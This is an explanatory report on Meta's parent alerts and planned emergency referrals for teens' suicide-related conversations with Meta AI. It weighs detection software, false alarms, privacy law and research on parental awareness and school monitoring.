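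Molly is furious that anyone read her chat and says she was just being dramatic. Karen says she understands the anger but would still like to know what has been going on. After a long silence, Molly says her friends dropped her in the autumn and that she has sometimes thought about dying since then. Karen asks whether she has a plan or has ever tried to hurt herself. Molly says no to both.

Karen calls Molly's paediatrician and gets an appointment for the next day. If Molly had described a plan or a recent attempt, Karen would have stayed with her and called 988 or 911, or taken her to an emergency department. Molly asks Karen not to tell anyone. Karen won't promise that, but agrees to let Molly decide what to tell her grandparents. That evening Karen locks up the medicines in the house, and after the appointment she asks Molly again how she is feeling.

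The morning would have begun the same way if Molly had only pasted in a song lyric. She could have cleared up the misunderstanding in a few minutes, but by then the counsellor would have taken her out of class and Karen would have left work.

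## When Meta contacts emergency services

When the chat alerts started in July 2026, Meta had no finished system for contacting emergency services about Meta AI conversations. It said it was "building the ability" to do so for adults and teens when a conversation suggests that someone may be at imminent risk of taking their own life. By early December, it had apparently not announced a launch in any country.

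Deschamps first wrote that Meta had launched tools to alert Canadian parents and first responders, but two paragraphs later said Meta was still building the first-responder alerts. ABC News described the status correctly from the start. On its suicide prevention page, Meta mentions contacting emergency services only for posts and live videos. That is weak evidence about Meta AI, because the page also omits the chat alerts, which have been running since July.

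It is unclear what a reviewer does in the meantime if a flagged conversation describes a suicide attempt in progress. In February Meta promised to keep alerting emergency services when it becomes aware of "anyone at imminent risk of physical harm", and a reviewer who reads such a conversation is aware of the risk. Staff could presumably phone emergency services before the system is finished. But Meta hasn't said that they would, so a parent who receives a chat alert can't assume that anyone has called for help.

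### The 19,000 referrals

Meta made more than 19,000 emergency referrals worldwide in 2025, according to its July announcement. It made them under its existing practice of alerting emergency services when it learns of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide. Since none came from conversations with Meta AI, the figure is a poor guide to how many referrals the new system will produce.

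The total averages about 52 referrals a day. Meta didn't break it down by country or age, so the number of teenagers is unknown. It also didn't separate the posts that its software detected from those that users reported.

### From a post to a wellness check

The existing process starts when a user reports a post or live video, or when Meta's software detects one. Software also ranks the reports so that staff see the most urgent ones first. Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), wrote in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) that reports marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others.

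A member of Meta's Community Operations team, which reviews reported content, then assesses the post. In 2017 the team had thousands of people, including a group trained specifically in suicide and self-harm. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook tried to have specialists available at any hour to call the authorities. Meta has disclosed less than this about the people who review Meta AI conversations.

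If the reviewer thinks the person needs support but isn't in immediate danger, Meta shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger seems imminent, staff must locate them. Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, said in 2018 that the company used AI to combine information about a person's location. In the United States, staff then usually call the local 911 centre, according to WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, an NPR story from that year. Dialling 911 from a Meta office would normally reach the wrong centre, so staff need direct numbers for emergency services in the person's area. Rosen wrote that Facebook had automated part of the search for these numbers.

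Emergency services decide how to respond. They may carry out a wellness check, in which police or other first responders visit the person to see whether they are safe.

The process depends heavily on having enough reviewers. Instagram took action on 1.3 million pieces of suicide and self-harm content in the first quarter of 2020, but only 275,000 in the second. Instagram (2020) attributed the low figure to the pandemic's effect on content review. Most of that content probably didn't need an emergency referral, but a shortage of reviewers could also delay urgent cases.

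### Facebook's detection software since 2017

Facebook relied on users to report worrying posts until March 2017, when it also began searching for them with AI. It considered the AI more accurate than users' reports, according to the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017). That November, it started extending the software beyond the United States, but not to the European Union. By then, the software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in a month.

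Facebook (2018) published a technical account the following February. Its engineers had started with a list of words and phrases associated with suicide, but people used the same words when joking about homework. The engineers therefore trained a classifier on posts that friends and relatives had reported and the reviewers' decisions about them.

The first version split text into short chunks and gave each one a weight, which was positive if the chunk was much more common in posts expressing suicidal thoughts than in other posts, and negative if it was much less common. One classifier scored the post this way and another scored the comments. A "random forest", a method that combines the results of many decision trees, then calculated a final score from those two scores, the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post. If the final score was high enough, the software sent the post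 to a reviewer.

Facebook later added neural networks, which can recognise that different words have similar meanings. It trained one on comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for a second review, to decide whether someone should be sent to help in person. Comments such as "Tell me where you are" were typical of the most urgent cases, while "I'm here for you" was more common in less urgent ones.

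The developers also had to reduce false alarms. Ordinary Facebook posts were of little use for training the classifier on difficult cases, because most have nothing to do with suicide. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how the developers improved the classifier by using posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless. Many contained the same jokes that earlier versions had misclassified. Meta could similarly train its Meta AI classifier on conversations that reviewers decide don't warrant an alert, but it hasn't said whether it does.

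Card reported in September 2018 that automated detection had led to more than 1,000 wellness checks since the previous year. Later in 2018, Davis put the number of reports at 3,500 in a year, or about ten a day. The figures may differ because Card's was out of date or because many reports didn't lead to a wellness check. Davis's figure also leaves out cases that began with a user's report, while the 19,000 referrals in 2025 may include them, so comparing those two totals can't show how much automated detection has grown.

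Other figures do show Instagram relying more on software. Of the suicide and self-harm content Instagram acted on in the second quarter of 2019, its technology found nearly 78% before any user reported it. A year later, the share was nearly 94%. These figures cover all such content that broke Instagram's rules or otherwise led to action, so the share for emergency referrals could be quite different.

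Since September 2021, the technical account and Card's article have carried a notice that they may be outdated. Meta now describes the software only briefly, but staff still review the posts. In 2018 Facebook wrote that its AI would never remove people from this process. Meta has not made that promise for the chat alerts.

### The limits in the European Union

Facebook approached Ireland's Data Protection Commission in early 2019 about using the software in the EU. The commission is Facebook's main EU privacy regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Facebook wanted to analyse users' posts and interactions, identify people at risk, and pass their details to police or voluntary organisations.

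The commission questioned whether Facebook had a legal basis and enough safeguards for this. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives special protection to sensitive data such as health information. Facebook argued that a public-interest exemption applied. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), the regulator suggested that Facebook consult European public health authorities before going ahead, and Facebook agreed.

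In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software only to remove content that broke its rules. The commission had no significant concerns about that narrower use, and Facebook introduced it in November. The software could hide posts from places such as Instagram's Explore page, or delete them if it rated them very likely to break the rules, but it couldn't send them to a reviewer who might call for help.

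Instagram's European policy director, Tara Hopkins, explained in The Independent's *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content* that staff could still review a post and use the detection technology if a user had reported it. If nobody had reported it, the software could remove a person's call for help without anyone checking on them. Daniel Reidenberg, who runs the suicide prevention organisation Save.org, warns more generally on Meta's suicide prevention page that when people share their pain and a platform removes it, a chance to save a life is missed.

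Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, said the project had "needed further thinking and analysis". Facebook replied that it was still discussing with the commission and health authorities how to expand the feature while protecting privacy, according to The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021). They do not appear to have announced an agreement since. Meta now says it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries", but does not list them.

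The same questions could delay emergency contact over Meta AI conversations in the EU, because that system would also use software to draw conclusions about a person's mental health and might send them to police. Alerting a parent is legally different because the teen has agreed to link their accounts. In 2020, the restrictions on referrals also applied in the United Kingdom, one of the four countries where the chat alerts began.

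### What changes in a private conversation

Facebook's engineers wrote in 2018 that reports and comments from friends and family were the strongest sign that someone was at risk. A conversation with Meta AI has neither, because nobody else can see it. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 and had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a Meta AI user also told no one else, only Meta's own detection could lead to an emergency referral.

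A private conversation may also contain information that a post lacks, since someone may describe a plan in detail over many messages and the chatbot can ask whether they are safe. This could partly make up for the missing comments. Meta can still see when a person is writing, which Facebook used as a signal because experts had told it that suicidal thoughts were more common in the early morning and on Sundays.

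Finding someone may be harder from a chat than from a public post. A post can include a photo of a recognisable place, and friends who see it may know where its author lives. In a chat, Meta may have to rely on account details, location data that the person has agreed to share, or their internet connection, which often indicates only a general area, such as a city, and that isn't precise enough for an ambulance crew. The chatbot could ask for an address, but a frightened person might refuse or leave the chat. Meta hasn't said what location information it would use or what it would do if it couldn't find someone.

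Imminent risk is also a much stricter condition than the one for alerting a parent. A teen who has thought about suicide for months but has no plan could trigger an alert but not a referral.

Even under the stricter condition, most referrals could be wrong, because such emergencies are rare. In the earlier example with invented numbers, reviewers received 1,178 flagged conversations. Suppose five of them involve a teen in immediate danger, and the reviewers recognise four. If they mistakenly see an emergency in 1% of the other 1,173, they make about 12 wrong referrals, and only a quarter of the 16 referrals would be correct. For at least half to be correct, the reviewers could make this mistake in no more than about one in 300 of the other conversations.

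Some of the 12 teens might still need help soon, so a visit could be useful. But the example shows why Meta can't simply extend its policy of alerting parents in doubtful cases to emergency referrals. Doing so would send police to many homes where a call from a parent or counsellor would have been enough.

### Whether a parent would be told first

Meta hasn't said whether it would tell a supervising parent before, while, or after it contacts emergency services. It also hasn't said whether it would try to reach the parent of a teen who isn't under supervision. Parent alerts would not apply to adult users.

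Telling the parent first could help if they are at home. They could reach the teen in seconds, remove anything dangerous and give the emergency services an exact address. A visit from police would also be less of a shock. But the parent might be asleep or on a flight and not see the notice, and if Meta waited for an answer, help could arrive too late. In some families, the parent may be the reason the teen is in danger.

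When OpenAI introduced its own parental notices in 2025, it said it was working out how to contact emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Trying parents first would spare some families a police visit, but OpenAI would have to decide how long to wait for them. Meta could avoid the wait by contacting parents and emergency services at the same time, which seems safer when a teen has described an attempt in progress.

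### The results and risks of wellness checks

Meta says its emergency referrals have saved lives, and some very probably have. But it counts the referrals without publishing what responders found. The 19,000 referrals could include people whom responders reached during an attempt, people who had been joking, and people nobody could find.

If nine in ten of Meta's referrals in 2025 concerned a real emergency, about 1,900 were mistaken, but if only half did, about 9,500 were. Meta has published nothing that would show which figure is closer to the truth.

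Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar, made this criticism in 2018, when Facebook had refused to share the software's accuracy rate. He wanted to know how many of that year's 3,500 reports had been real emergencies. He argued that Facebook should proceed cautiously and openly and examine the evidence, because the software could lead to a police visit. According to WHYY, Davis replied that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". She said Facebook was working closely with mental health and suicide prevention experts to act responsibly.

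Davis's answer is a reasonable argument for keeping the software's exact signals secret, but a much less convincing one for withholding results. Nobody could evade detection by learning what percentage of wellness checks found a person in danger, or how many people responders took to hospital. A better reason would be that Meta doesn't know the results, since emergency services may not share them, but Davis didn't say that in the NPR story.

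Facebook explained some of its reasoning in *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), which discusses the competing values behind its suicide prevention tools and how the company tried to balance them. This helps readers judge the company's intentions, but they would need figures on outcomes to judge whether the balance was right.

Marks described the possible harms in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), including violent confrontations with police, needless confinement in hospital and worse mental health. He also warned that an intervention could increase the risk of suicide. These are reasons for caution, but a list of risks doesn't show how often each one occurs. Without those rates and the number of people wellness checks save, it is impossible to say how certain Meta should be before it makes a referral.

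Crisis lines usually try to help without sending police or an ambulance. The 988 Lifeline in the United States has said that fewer than 2% of its calls require emergency services. Its counsellors can ask a caller about a plan, agree on steps to stay safe and call back later. A Meta reviewer reading a transcript apparently can't do any of this. Meta could connect the person with a trained counsellor before calling the police when there is time, but it hasn't announced that it will.

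Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was concerned about where this kind of monitoring might lead. He expected companies to start with something everyone agrees is terrible, such as suicide, and then apply the same technology to other problems. Davis said at the time that Facebook had already experimented with using AI to detect inappropriate interactions between adults and minors. Many people would welcome that use, and part of Calo's point is that each extension can seem reasonable by itself.

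Marks also feared that people would stop talking openly about suicide if they thought it could lead to a police visit. The effect could be stronger with a chatbot, because some people confide in one to keep other people from finding out. A teen who fears a police visit might leave out the plan or the date, details that would show a reviewer how urgent the danger is.

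## Whether telling parents helps

No one appears to have published an evaluation of Meta's chat alerts. Meta said at launch that it would monitor whether it had chosen the right approach, but it has released no results for these alerts or the earlier search alerts. Nobody outside the company can say how many parents acted on an alert, how many teens got treatment because of one, or how often an alert made things worse at home.

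Meta could answer some of these questions by surveying parents and teens a few weeks after each alert. Proving that alerts prevent suicides would be much harder. Few teens who think about suicide die by it, so a study would have to follow a very large number of families. The closest evidence comes from parents who received similar alerts from a monitoring app, from research on treatment and confidentiality, and from schools that scan students' accounts.

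### Parents alerted by a monitoring app

*Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 US parents soon after an app called MMGuardian warned them of a possible suicide risk. Parents pay for the app, which runs on the child's phone and checks texts, social media and web browsing. The children were 14 on average.

Before the alert, 32% of the parents did not know of any risk. About 70% looked at the alert within five minutes. The table shows some of what they did next.

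| Response to the alert | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
| Asked the child directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Took steps such as locking up potentially lethal items | About a third |
| Limited the child's use of a phone or other device | Nearly a third |
| Limited the child's time with friends | Just under 10% |

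Few parents punished the child, ignored the alert, called 911 or went to an emergency room. 62% said the alert had a positive effect on their relationship with the child, and 35% said it had no effect. But about a quarter thought the child now trusted them less, so an alert can evidently start a good conversation and still feel like spying to the teen.

These results come only from parents. Burke and colleagues warn that the children may have felt differently, since many young people say it went badly when their parents found out. The survey closed 14 days after each alert, too soon to show whether children who lost trust stopped confiding in their parents. The researchers also left out parents who weren't worried at all after reading the alert, so the study can't show how families deal with obvious false alarms.

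The families were unusual too. Three-quarters of the children had already had mental health treatment, and over half of the parents had thought about suicide themselves. Parents who supervise a teen on Instagram probably know less about their child's risk on average, so more of them might learn something new from an alert, but they may also be less prepared to respond well.

Burke and colleagues note that MMGuardian's alerts sometimes pick up slang or a message about another person, and that parents may quickly see there is no cause for concern. Unlike these, Meta's alerts leave out the teen's words, so a parent can't dismiss a false alarm by reading them and has to ask the teen.

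### What parents know

The main argument for the alerts is that many parents don't know their child is suicidal. *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts* describes interviews with 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and, in almost every case, a parent or stepparent. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Parents and Teens Don't See Eye to Eye on Suicide Risk*, half of the parents were unaware of their adolescent's suicidal thoughts, and more than three-quarters were unaware of thoughts about death and dying. The study's abstract reports agreement of 0.47 on suicidal thoughts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

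Adolescents also denied 48.4% of their parents' reports that they had thought about suicide, according to Psychiatric News (2019). Some of those parents may have been wrong, but some of the adolescents were probably hiding the thoughts or had forgotten them. So if a parent asks after an alert and the child says no, the child may still have had suicidal thoughts. The interviews covered thoughts at any time in the child's life, so parents who didn't know about them had not necessarily missed a current crisis.

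A 2026 study of Latinx families in the United States, *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation*, had a similar result. In 8.3% of pairs of young people and their caregivers, only the young person reported having thoughts of killing themselves. In another 5.0%, the caregiver also reported that the young person had these thoughts. So about six in ten caregivers of young people who reported such thoughts didn't report them.

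Some teens tell nobody about their suicidal thoughts. For *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) used Instagram advertisements to recruit 154 teens aged 13 to 17 who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of these, 28% had told no one among their family and peers. The researchers had excluded 30 teens who had told everyone in their lives, and including them lowers the share to about 23%.

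The study suggests that teens may stay silent even in a good relationship. About a third of the teens named a parent as the person they most often shared personal matters with but hadn't told about this. Those who had told nobody tended to feel closer to the person they named than the other teens did. An alert might start a conversation that such a teen and their parent would both welcome but wouldn't have begun themselves.

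### What parents can do once they know

Parents can make the home safer, and usually have to arrange any treatment. Burke and colleagues describe restricting access to lethal items as an effective way to reduce suicide risk that depends on parents when the person at risk is a child. Yet only about a third of the parents they surveyed did this after an alert. Some others may have locked things up earlier, but alerts should probably still give this advice prominently.

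The evidence on treatment is stronger, though less direct. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents* (Johansson, Wilbe Ramsay and colleagues, 2025) combined 21 randomised trials with 3,263 participants who had recently harmed themselves. The best-supported treatment was dialectical behaviour therapy for adolescents, which teaches teens to manage intense emotions and gives their parents extensive training. In three trials with 283 adolescents, it reduced the share who self-harmed by 12 percentage points compared with other care, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 points.

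An online programme with 11 modules for the teen and six for the parents reduced the share of teens who injured themselves without suicidal intent by 20 percentage points. This result comes from two trials with 196 participants, and the researchers had low certainty in it.

But involving the family isn't enough by itself. In a trial with 832 young people, six to eight sessions of family therapy did not reduce self-harm. The odds of suicidal thoughts were 36% lower after 12 months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 18 months. *Does treatment method matter?*, an earlier analysis of 2,962 patients, found that family-centred therapy had a moderate effect on suicidal thoughts. None of this evidence shows an effect on deaths. Johansson and colleagues counted at most one suicide in any treatment group, too few to compare.

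These trials tested months of therapy, and an alert on a parent's phone is only a possible first step towards it. The parent has to take the alert seriously, the teen has to accept help, and the family has to find and afford a therapist. The trials provide evidence for certain therapies at the last stage, treatment. Burke's survey offers some evidence about the first stage, but no study has followed families from an alert through to treatment.

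### The supporters' arguments

Larry Magid argues that the chat alerts can protect teens with limited loss of privacy. He says Meta struck the right balance by alerting parents only after a careful review finds signs of risk. His organisation, ConnectSafely, adds that technology can't replace caring adults but may help connect teens with them.

The evidence on parents' awareness supports Magid's premise that many parents need to be told. It doesn't show that Meta has found the right balance, which depends on how often the alerts are wrong and how teens react to them. The alerts also intrude on more teens than Magid's description suggests, because Meta's policy for doubtful cases means some parents will be alerted about a teen who was joking.

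Two other experts endorsed the earlier search alerts in Meta's February announcement, and their reasoning also applies to conversations with AI. Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, said enabling a parent to step in can be extremely important when a young person searches for suicide or self-harm. He called the alerts a meaningful step that child safety experts had been pushing for.

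Vicki Shotbolt, chief executive of the British family organisation Parent Zone, said parents need information to support their teens. She also expected the alerts to give parents "greater peace of mind", because they would know if their teen was trying to find this kind of content. The peace-of-mind argument is the weakest one supporters make. Getting no alert may mean that a teen is fine, but it may also mean that the system missed the conversation or that the teen used another chatbot. The alerts would do harm if parents who didn't get one concluded that they didn't need to ask their teen.

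### Whether teens will stop confiding

The most serious objection to the alerts is that teens may say less once they know their parents could find out. Research on doctors and therapists gives good reason to expect this. According to the review *A Matter of Trust*, minors are more reluctant to seek care, and sometimes go without it, because they worry that a doctor will tell their parents about sensitive subjects.

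The same fear affects what they disclose about suicide. In interviews for *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, adolescents said they were less likely to answer a suicide questionnaire honestly because they feared their caregivers' reactions and didn't know what doctors had to tell parents. One participant said friends had raised the subject with their parents and been told to get over it. Young people in a 2026 British study, *Seen but not heard*, said fear of their parents finding out made it harder to seek help from mental health services or confide in anyone. Some didn't want to worry a parent who was already struggling.

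*Non-disclosing youth* surveyed young people who had thought about suicide in the past year and had access to a mental health professional, and found that 39% had not told the professional about those thoughts. Spears and colleagues list fear that parents would find out among the barriers to disclosure commonly reported in research, along with fear of being hospitalized and of losing independence.

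In Spears's own survey, teens rated their reasons for staying silent from 0 to 4. Wanting to deal with it themselves averaged 2.6, fear of a negative reaction 2.4, and not wanting anyone to intervene 1.5. Confiding in a chatbot almost entirely avoids the first two concerns, which may be why some teens do it, but an alert to their parents brings both back.

None of these studies measured what teens tell a chatbot, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 supervised teens at risk would confide in Meta AI if it never told anyone. If 20 of them stop because of the alerts, and Meta detects three-quarters of the remaining 80, the parents of 60 teens receive an alert. That is a large gain if most of those parents help. But the 20 who stopped confiding also lose the chatbot's helpline suggestions, and they are likely to include the teens with the most to fear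 from their parents.

Those teens can easily switch to a chatbot that isn't linked to a parent's account. In *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a school district counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said the district's monitoring software was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". Zoe Reiland, a teenager in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period.

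Some teens want an adult to notice. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent in the Seattle area, described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages on a monitored account because the student knew a staff member would read them. A teen who can't say "I want to die" to a parent might similarly say it to Meta AI so that the parent gets an alert.

Human review doesn't answer this objection, and a stranger reading the conversation could put some teens off even more. Alerting parents in doubtful cases strengthens the objection, because a teen can't be confident that a dark joke or a vague remark will stay private. Supervision is a better answer, since the teen agreed to it and can end it. But a teen who accepted supervision in 2025 agreed to time limits and similar controls, before Meta added any alerts about suicide.

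Explaining the alerts more clearly to teens might help. *A Matter of Trust* reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to talk about sensitive subjects. But clinicians in those settings could promise some privacy, so a chatbot that explained its alerts might not have the same effect. The explanation would at least let teens decide what to share knowing that their parents might be alerted.

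A chatbot can also involve the teen in the decision. When a student's message suggests serious danger, Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, asks whether it has understood correctly. If the student says yes, it asks what is happening, suggests a crisis line, helps the student write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a clinical team member checks the conversation within 24 hours, according to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*. This lets a student who was joking say so, and lets one who was serious know that the system has noticed. Meta hasn't described a step like this.

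### Teens with hostile or abusive parents

Alerts rely on parents to help, but for some teens a parent is a cause of the distress. Lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender teens have particular reason to worry about what a parent might learn. These teens are more likely than their peers to have depression and suicidal thoughts, and many turn to the internet for support, as Bryan and Lurye report.

A records request accidentally gave the reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents from Vancouver's monitoring software. One gay teenager had written in an online diary about struggling with homophobic parents. At least six students had written about their sexuality or gender in documents that the software then sent to school officials, potentially outing them.

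An LGBTQ advocate told the school board in Durham, North Carolina, that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using the software, partly because of that risk. These individual cases show how an alert can expose a teen, but not how often it happens.

Burke's survey offers little evidence about teens whose parents don't know they are transgender or gender diverse. Parents described 13% of the children in the survey that way, so those parents already knew. The survey also found few hostile reactions, but an abusive parent is unlikely to volunteer for a study about a child's mental health or to report punishing the child.

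Meta's alerts leave out the teen's words, which helps protect teens from being outed. In the Durham case, a similar rule might have kept the student's secret, depending on what the school told the family. The protection is incomplete because the parent will ask what is wrong, and a frightened teen may find it hard to explain suicidal thoughts without revealing their cause.

Making supervision voluntary also helps less in these homes than elsewhere. A teen with a controlling parent has more reason than most to refuse but may not feel free to, and Meta notifies the parent if the teen later ends supervision.

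A human reviewer could make the biggest difference. If a teen writes that they want to die because their father hits them, a person can see that alerting the father might be dangerous. But Meta's announcement mentions no exception for such cases, and each teen has only one supervising parent, so Meta has no second adult to alert instead. The rule for doubtful cases doesn't address this danger, because it concerns only the teen's intent.

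### Schools that monitor students' accounts

US schools have used similar technology for years, on a much larger scale. In a survey cited in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored students online. Most parents, teachers and administrators support monitoring to detect risks of harm, but students are divided.

Gaggle, one of the largest providers, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Its process resembles Meta's. Software scans what students write on school accounts and devices, and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, which then decides whether to tell the parents. The Vancouver counsellor said parents are told immediately in about half of cases, and added, "A lot of times, families don't know."

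#### False alarms after human review

According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), the company analysed nearly 6.9 billion pieces of content in the 2024–25 school year. People reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, and the company sent 482,203 incidents to school districts. That is about one incident for every 18 items reviewed, so the reviewers appear to filter out a lot.

Many of the remaining alerts are false alarms. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 alerts that Gaggle sent to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds nonissues, and more than 200 came from homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

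This is the best available evidence on what human review might achieve for Meta, and it isn't encouraging. The comparison is imperfect because Gaggle also looks for violence, bullying and nudity, and some of its mistakes come from those categories. A system that covers only suicide and self-harm could do better. But Meta deliberately alerts parents in doubtful cases, which raises the share of false alarms.

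False alarms affect many students. In Vancouver, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of enrolment. At one arts school, it flagged about one in four students, perhaps because students there write more fiction. School staff saw some value even in mistaken alerts. Chele Pierce, a counsellor, said they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. Parents gain less from a mistaken alert because they already know their child, and they usually have no professional training for the conversation that follows.

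#### Effects on suicide and care

The most favourable evidence concerns GoGuardian Beacon, a competing product. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 US counties where schools had used Beacon for a sustained period with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference was still significant after adjustment for population and region.

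This method compares changes over time, so it removes fixed differences between the counties, but it can't rule out that something else changed in the Beacon counties during the pandemic. For example, districts that bought the software may also have hired more counsellors. According to the study, its findings can support only limited conclusions about cause. GoGuardian (2025) writes "We analyzed" when describing the work, which suggests that the company took part.

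GoGuardian also cites the school district of Neosho, Missouri, where student suicides fell from an average of two a year to none in four years, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. But a company with many customers can choose its best example, and a district is most likely to buy such software after an unusually bad period, when deaths would often fall anyway.

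Independent researchers have been more cautious. A 2023 report by RAND, a US research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks and noted that no study had comprehensively examined the software's effect on suicide prevention. RAND still considered it potentially useful, K-12 Dive reported. In an essay for Time, RAND researchers pointed out that nobody had studied how many at-risk students the programs miss or documented what happens to students after an alert. They concluded that it wasn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

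Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND report's authors, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention if a school has too few mental health counsellors. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three years, about as much as one extra counsellor. Meta's alerts are free to families, but they also depend on care being available. An alert only partly helps a parent who then can't get an appointment for three months.

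Officials in Polk County, Florida, have given one of the few figures on what follows an alert. The district's safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under a state law for people who may harm themselves or others. Some of those students may have been in grave danger, but Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

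#### Students' accounts of harm

The worst case in Lurye's report involved an offensive joke, not suicide. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee joked about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

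Other students describe a loss of trust. In Durham, a teacher had promised confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and a student was "blindsided" when Gaggle alerted school officials to something private. A classmate, Glenn Thompson, said nobody in the room, including the teacher, had known about the software. In Lawrence, student journalists and artists have sued the district, alleging that it searches all students' expression without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World.

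Meta's design avoids much of this. Its chat alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, so an offensive joke about other people shouldn't trigger one. The alerts go to a parent, who can't expel or arrest anyone. Supervision is optional, whereas students often have to use a monitored account. When Tim Reiland, Zoe's father, asked if she could bring her own laptop to school, the district refused.

The Durham student's complaint is harder to answer. A general notice in July that the feature exists may mean little to a teen who opens a chat in November, upset and alone. The protection against police involvement may also be temporary, because Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about conversations.
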